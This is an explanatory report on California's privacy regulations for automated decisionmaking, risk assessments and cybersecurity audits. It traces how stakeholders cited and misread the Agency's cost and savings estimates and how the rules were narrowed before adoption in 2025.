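IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported on the debate. The chair, Jennifer Urban, said that the law required the Agency to write these rules and that the Agency already faced a lawsuit for being late. Another member, Drew Liebert, called the risks of automated decisions "profound" and doubted that the legislature would examine them as thoroughly.

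Alastair Mactaggart, founder of the advocacy group Californians for Consumer Privacy, cast the only dissenting vote. He objected mainly to the scope of the rules. According to the law firm Metaverse Law, he gave the example of a simple spreadsheet, which could force a low-risk business to write a risk assessment. He also thought that the risk assessments and appeals would stretch the Agency's resources. The Agency expected to spend $129,035 a year on complaints and filings, or about $2.50 for each of the 52,326 covered businesses, which gives his worry some support.

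### How business groups and legislators used the cost figures

Most business speakers at the meeting cited the assessment, and several misread it. In the transcript from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024), Tasia Kieffer of the Los Angeles County Business Federation said it predicted "$31 billion in direct cost to businesses" and a $50 billion shortfall in investment. Clint Olivier of the Central Valley Business Federation made the same mistake. The assessment estimated the direct cost at $3.5 billion, and the economists' model predicted that investment would fall by $31 billion and total output by $50 billion.

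Kieffer and Olivier also said that 66% of the affected businesses were small. The August assessment counted at most 27,659 small businesses out of 52,326, or 53%, and described even that count as too high.

Olivier said the Agency expected a net loss of nearly 100,000 jobs over the next 10 to 12 years. The assessment forecast 98,000 fewer jobs than the baseline in the first year, but over 230,000 more by the tenth. Olivier's statement misreports the assessment by leaving out the later gain. It is less misleading about the rules themselves, because that gain depended on the inflated forecast of cybercrime.

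The Agency's summary form mistakenly gave the ten-year average of $1.0 billion as the ongoing annual cost, and this error spread further. Julian Canete of the California Hispanic Chambers of Commerce told the board that the rules would cost $3.5 billion initially and then $1 billion a year for ten years. Eighteen members of the California Legislature repeated both figures in February in *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025). Adding $3.5 billion to ten years at $1 billion gives $13.5 billion, while the assessment's ten-year total was $9.7 billion. The same addition probably explains why the California Chamber of Commerce's campaign page, *California Privacy Protection Agency's Overreach Will Drive Up Costs & Stifle Innovation*, put the cost at $14 billion and attributed the figure to the Agency.

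The legislators' letter was mainly about AI. They argued that the Agency had no authority to regulate it and asked for narrower ADMT rules, citing the cost of the whole package as a reason. The ADMT rules accounted for $835 million of the $3.5 billion, or 24%. Adding every risk assessment, including those unrelated to ADMT or AI, would raise the share to only 30%. Canete also cited the $3.5 billion, but he asked the board to advance the audit and risk assessment rules, which made up about two-thirds of the first-year cost, and to work with the governor and legislature on ADMT and AI.

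The legislators correctly described the 98,000 job losses as initial, but mentioned neither the projected savings nor the later gains. They also warned that the board's votes could worsen the state's finances in 2025, two years before the economists expected any compliance costs. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025) reported that Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, the letter's lead signer, said the California Chamber of Commerce had drafted it. The Chamber declined to say whether it had played a role.

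The technology policy think tank ITIF (2025) argued that the broad definition of ADMT would cover low-risk tools and create "costly compliance burdens with little consumer benefit." The assessment put no dollar value on what people would gain from the ADMT rules, so it can't show whether the benefit is small.

Supporters who spoke during the opening public comments relied much less on the economics. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports cited a survey of more than 2,000 American adults, most of whom were uncomfortable with algorithms making decisions such as screening tenants. Kara Williams of EPIC, a privacy research and advocacy group, argued that the Agency should publish information from risk assessments. Neither mentioned the $66.3 billion in projected savings. The Agency used the savings figures most.

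### The governor's letter and the narrower draft

On April 4, 2025, the board discussed the public comments. It told the staff to narrow the draft, partly out of concern about costs to business, according to Privacy World's *The Future for California's Latest Generation of Privacy Regulations Is Uncertain* (2025).

Governor Gavin Newsom warned the board in an April 23 letter that the rules could "create significant unintended consequences and impose substantial costs," according to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*. The passages KQED quoted contain no dollar figure. Jake Snow, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, replied that the letter repeated industry talking points and that the Agency had broad authority to write the rules.

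Newsom's letter arrived almost three weeks after the board asked for narrower rules, and he wrote that he was "pleased" with that decision. But his office had been raising its concerns with the staff for a year, so the letter's timing does not show how much influence he had.

On May 1 the board voted 5 to 0 to seek comments on a much narrower draft. Urban described the ADMT rules as "cut to the bone", according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025). The Agency estimated that the new draft would cut businesses' first-year costs by about $2.25 billion, or 64%, which leaves roughly $1.2 billion.

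The ten-year cost estimate fell by half, from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. In its final statement of reasons, the California Privacy Protection Agency divided the new total among the four parts of the package. The August column below divides the old total using the economists' assumption that the costs of audits, ADMT and risk assessments would fall at the same rate after the first year.

| Part of the package | Ten-year cost, August 2024 | Ten-year cost, final rules | Change |
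|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $6.2 billion | $3.4 billion | −45% |
| ADMT rules | $2.5 billion | $0.4 billion | −82% |
| Risk assessments | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion | −1% |
| Updates to existing CCPA rules | $0.4 billion | $0.3 billion | −11% |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion | −50% |

Although the public argument was mostly about AI, the audits account for more of the fall than the ADMT rules do.

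### ADMT, advertising and AI training

Under the new definition, technology counts as ADMT only if a business uses it to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The ADMT rules now apply only to significant decisions. The Agency removed insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions, and specified that the list does not include advertising.

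The Agency estimated that 10% of covered businesses, or 5,233, would still have to comply. LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules*, a CalMatters report, gives the resulting first-year cost as $143 million, down from $834 million. The old estimate of time and wages produces exactly this figure:

5,233 × 300 hours × $91.14 = $143 million.

The Agency therefore lowered its estimate of the number of businesses and left the cost for each one unchanged. The number of businesses fell by 90% but the cost by only 83%, because the 90% is measured against all 52,326 businesses, whereas the old cost was an average of three scenarios that covered, on average, 58% of them.

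The Agency based the 10% on its "knowledge and expertise" about how businesses use ADMT. The economists had no data on this in August 2024, and the Agency cited none for the new figure. If 20% of businesses had to comply, the cost would double.

Critics told CalMatters that businesses could avoid the rules by claiming a tool only advises a human. Some businesses may instead add a real human reviewer so that the rules no longer apply. The Agency did not include the cost of paying these reviewers.

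The Agency also removed profiling for behavioral advertising from both the ADMT and the risk assessment rules. It estimated that this would reduce the number of businesses needing a risk assessment by only 2%, presumably because most businesses that profile people for advertising also share personal information, and sharing it still requires an assessment.

Training AI no longer triggers the ADMT rules. A business may still need a risk assessment if it intends to use personal information to train certain technology, but it makes fewer disclosures. The Agency did not estimate the saving from this change separately. It included the change among several that together cut the time needed for a risk assessment by 10%.

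With 2% fewer businesses and 10% fewer hours, the estimated cost of risk assessments should have fallen by about 12%. The ten-year figure hardly changed, and the Agency did not explain why.

The Agency cut the cost of the updates by $51.6 million by deleting several small duties, including tagging contested information and telling people where to complain.

### Audits

The Agency cut the hours in its cost estimate for an audit by 25%, because auditors would no longer have to explain why parts of the standard did not apply to a business, and businesses would no longer have to present the report to their boards of directors.

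It also applied a 30% discount to every business, which the economists had given only to firms with a security framework. The Agency reasoned that existing law already requires reasonable security, so every business should already be using a framework. Together, the two changes lower the total cost of first audits for all 25,167 firms from $2.05 billion to about $1.14 billion.

The extended discount accounts for roughly half of that reduction, and it corrects the baseline without changing what any business has to do. It is consistent with the economists' assumption of full compliance, but it makes the estimate a worse guide to what businesses will spend. Industry contacts had told the economists that only 10% of firms with revenue under $100 million used a framework. The other 90% will pay more than the Agency now estimates, whether or not the rules cause the extra spending.

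The Agency also phased in the audits, which mainly affects the first-year figure. The other changes alone would have lowered the first-year cost to about $1.8 billion. The remaining $0.5 billion or so of the first-year saving is money that businesses will spend later.

Audits now make up 71% of the ten-year cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked the Agency to require them only every three years, which would have reduced the total much further. But the Agency says the statute requires annual audits, so this change would probably need new legislation.

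The hypothetical online retailer would benefit from most of these changes. Its audit would cost about $29,500, a risk assessment $6,100 and the updates $6,100, for a total of about $42,000 instead of $97,000. This assumes that its hiring manager looks at more than the software's score and can overrule it. If the manager just accepted the score, the ADMT rules would still apply and add about $27,300.

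### Higher savings from narrower rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency also recalculated the savings. It lowered the first-year figure from $1.5 billion to $1.0 billion because the audits would start later, but raised the ten-year total from $186 billion to $282 billion.

Narrower rules should not prevent more crime. The total rose because the ten-year period moved from 2027–2036 to 2028–2037, which dropped the year with the smallest savings and added one with savings of $111 billion. For the nine years that both forecasts cover, savings are about $14 billion lower in the later forecast.

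The Agency also calculated the $111 billion without correcting the growth-rate error that Genest and Williams had pointed out in November 2024. With their corrected rates, savings in 2037 would be about $7 billion. The total for the new period would be about $32 billion before allowing for the delay in audits, still far more than the $4.8 billion cost. Without the doubtful factor of five for unreported crime, the total would be about $6.5 billion.

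The Agency was also inconsistent about security frameworks. It lowered its estimate of audit costs by assuming that every business already uses a framework, but it did not lower the estimated savings, even though a business that already uses one has less for an audit to fix.

The revised job forecasts are hard to believe as well. The first-year cost fell by 64%, but the predicted job losses fell only from 98,000 to 92,000. If compliance costs caused the losses in the model, the losses should have fallen much more. The predicted tenth-year gain rose from 233,000 jobs to 358,000, again because of the larger savings forecast.

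When the board adopted the rules, the Agency's executive director, Tom Kemp, used the new totals to defend them. IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* reports that he compared the $4.8 billion cost with the earlier estimate of $10 billion and cited $282 billion in benefits. The cost comparison was fair, apart from rounding and the change to the baseline. The benefit figure was about nine times what the corrected growth rates support, and none of it came from the ADMT rules, the subject of most of the argument.

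### The alternatives in the assessment

The California Privacy Protection Agency compared the final rules with a less strict and a stricter alternative on its revised Form 399:

| Option | Ten-year cost | Ten-year savings |
|---|---|---|
| Final rules | $4.8 billion | $282 billion |
| Less strict alternative | $7.8 billion | $60.1 billion |
| Stricter alternative | $19.6 billion | $186 billion |

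The less strict alternative would have required fewer firms to conduct audits and dropped the requirements on profiling people for advertising. The stricter one would have applied the rules on audits, risk assessments and automated decisions to more firms.

The Agency seems to have updated only its estimates for the final rules, since the "less strict" alternative now costs 60% more than they do. That would explain why the final rules appear to be both the cheapest option and the one with the largest savings. The original package, at $9.7 billion, is a better baseline for judging the alternatives. The less strict alternative would have cost about 20% less than that package, and the stricter one about twice as much.

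The estimated savings from the stricter alternative were $186 billion, the same as from the original package, so the additional $10 billion in costs would have prevented no additional crime. The savings formula already counted every loss reported to the FBI, so the total could not rise when the rules covered more firms.

### Adoption and deadlines

The board adopted the rules 5–0 on July 24, 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*. CalChamber (2025) said the same day that the rules would cause "significant harm to the state's already-struggling economy", and that requests from the governor and legislators had "fallen on deaf ears." The second complaint is hard to reconcile with the draft's estimated cost, which had fallen by half since those requests began.

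Privacy groups had the opposite complaint. EPIC's *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking* says they were "deeply disappointed" by how much the Agency had weakened the rules.

The Office of Administrative Law approved the package in September, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), and the rules took effect on January 1, 2026. The main deadlines come later:

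- January 1, 2027: businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions must comply with the ADMT rules.
- December 31, 2027: businesses must finish risk assessments for uses of personal information that began before the rules took effect. They must send the Agency the required information by April 1, 2028.
- April 1, 2030: the phase-in of cybersecurity audits, which begins in January 2027, ends.

As of early December 2026, none of these dates had passed, so nobody could compare the estimates with a full year of actual costs.
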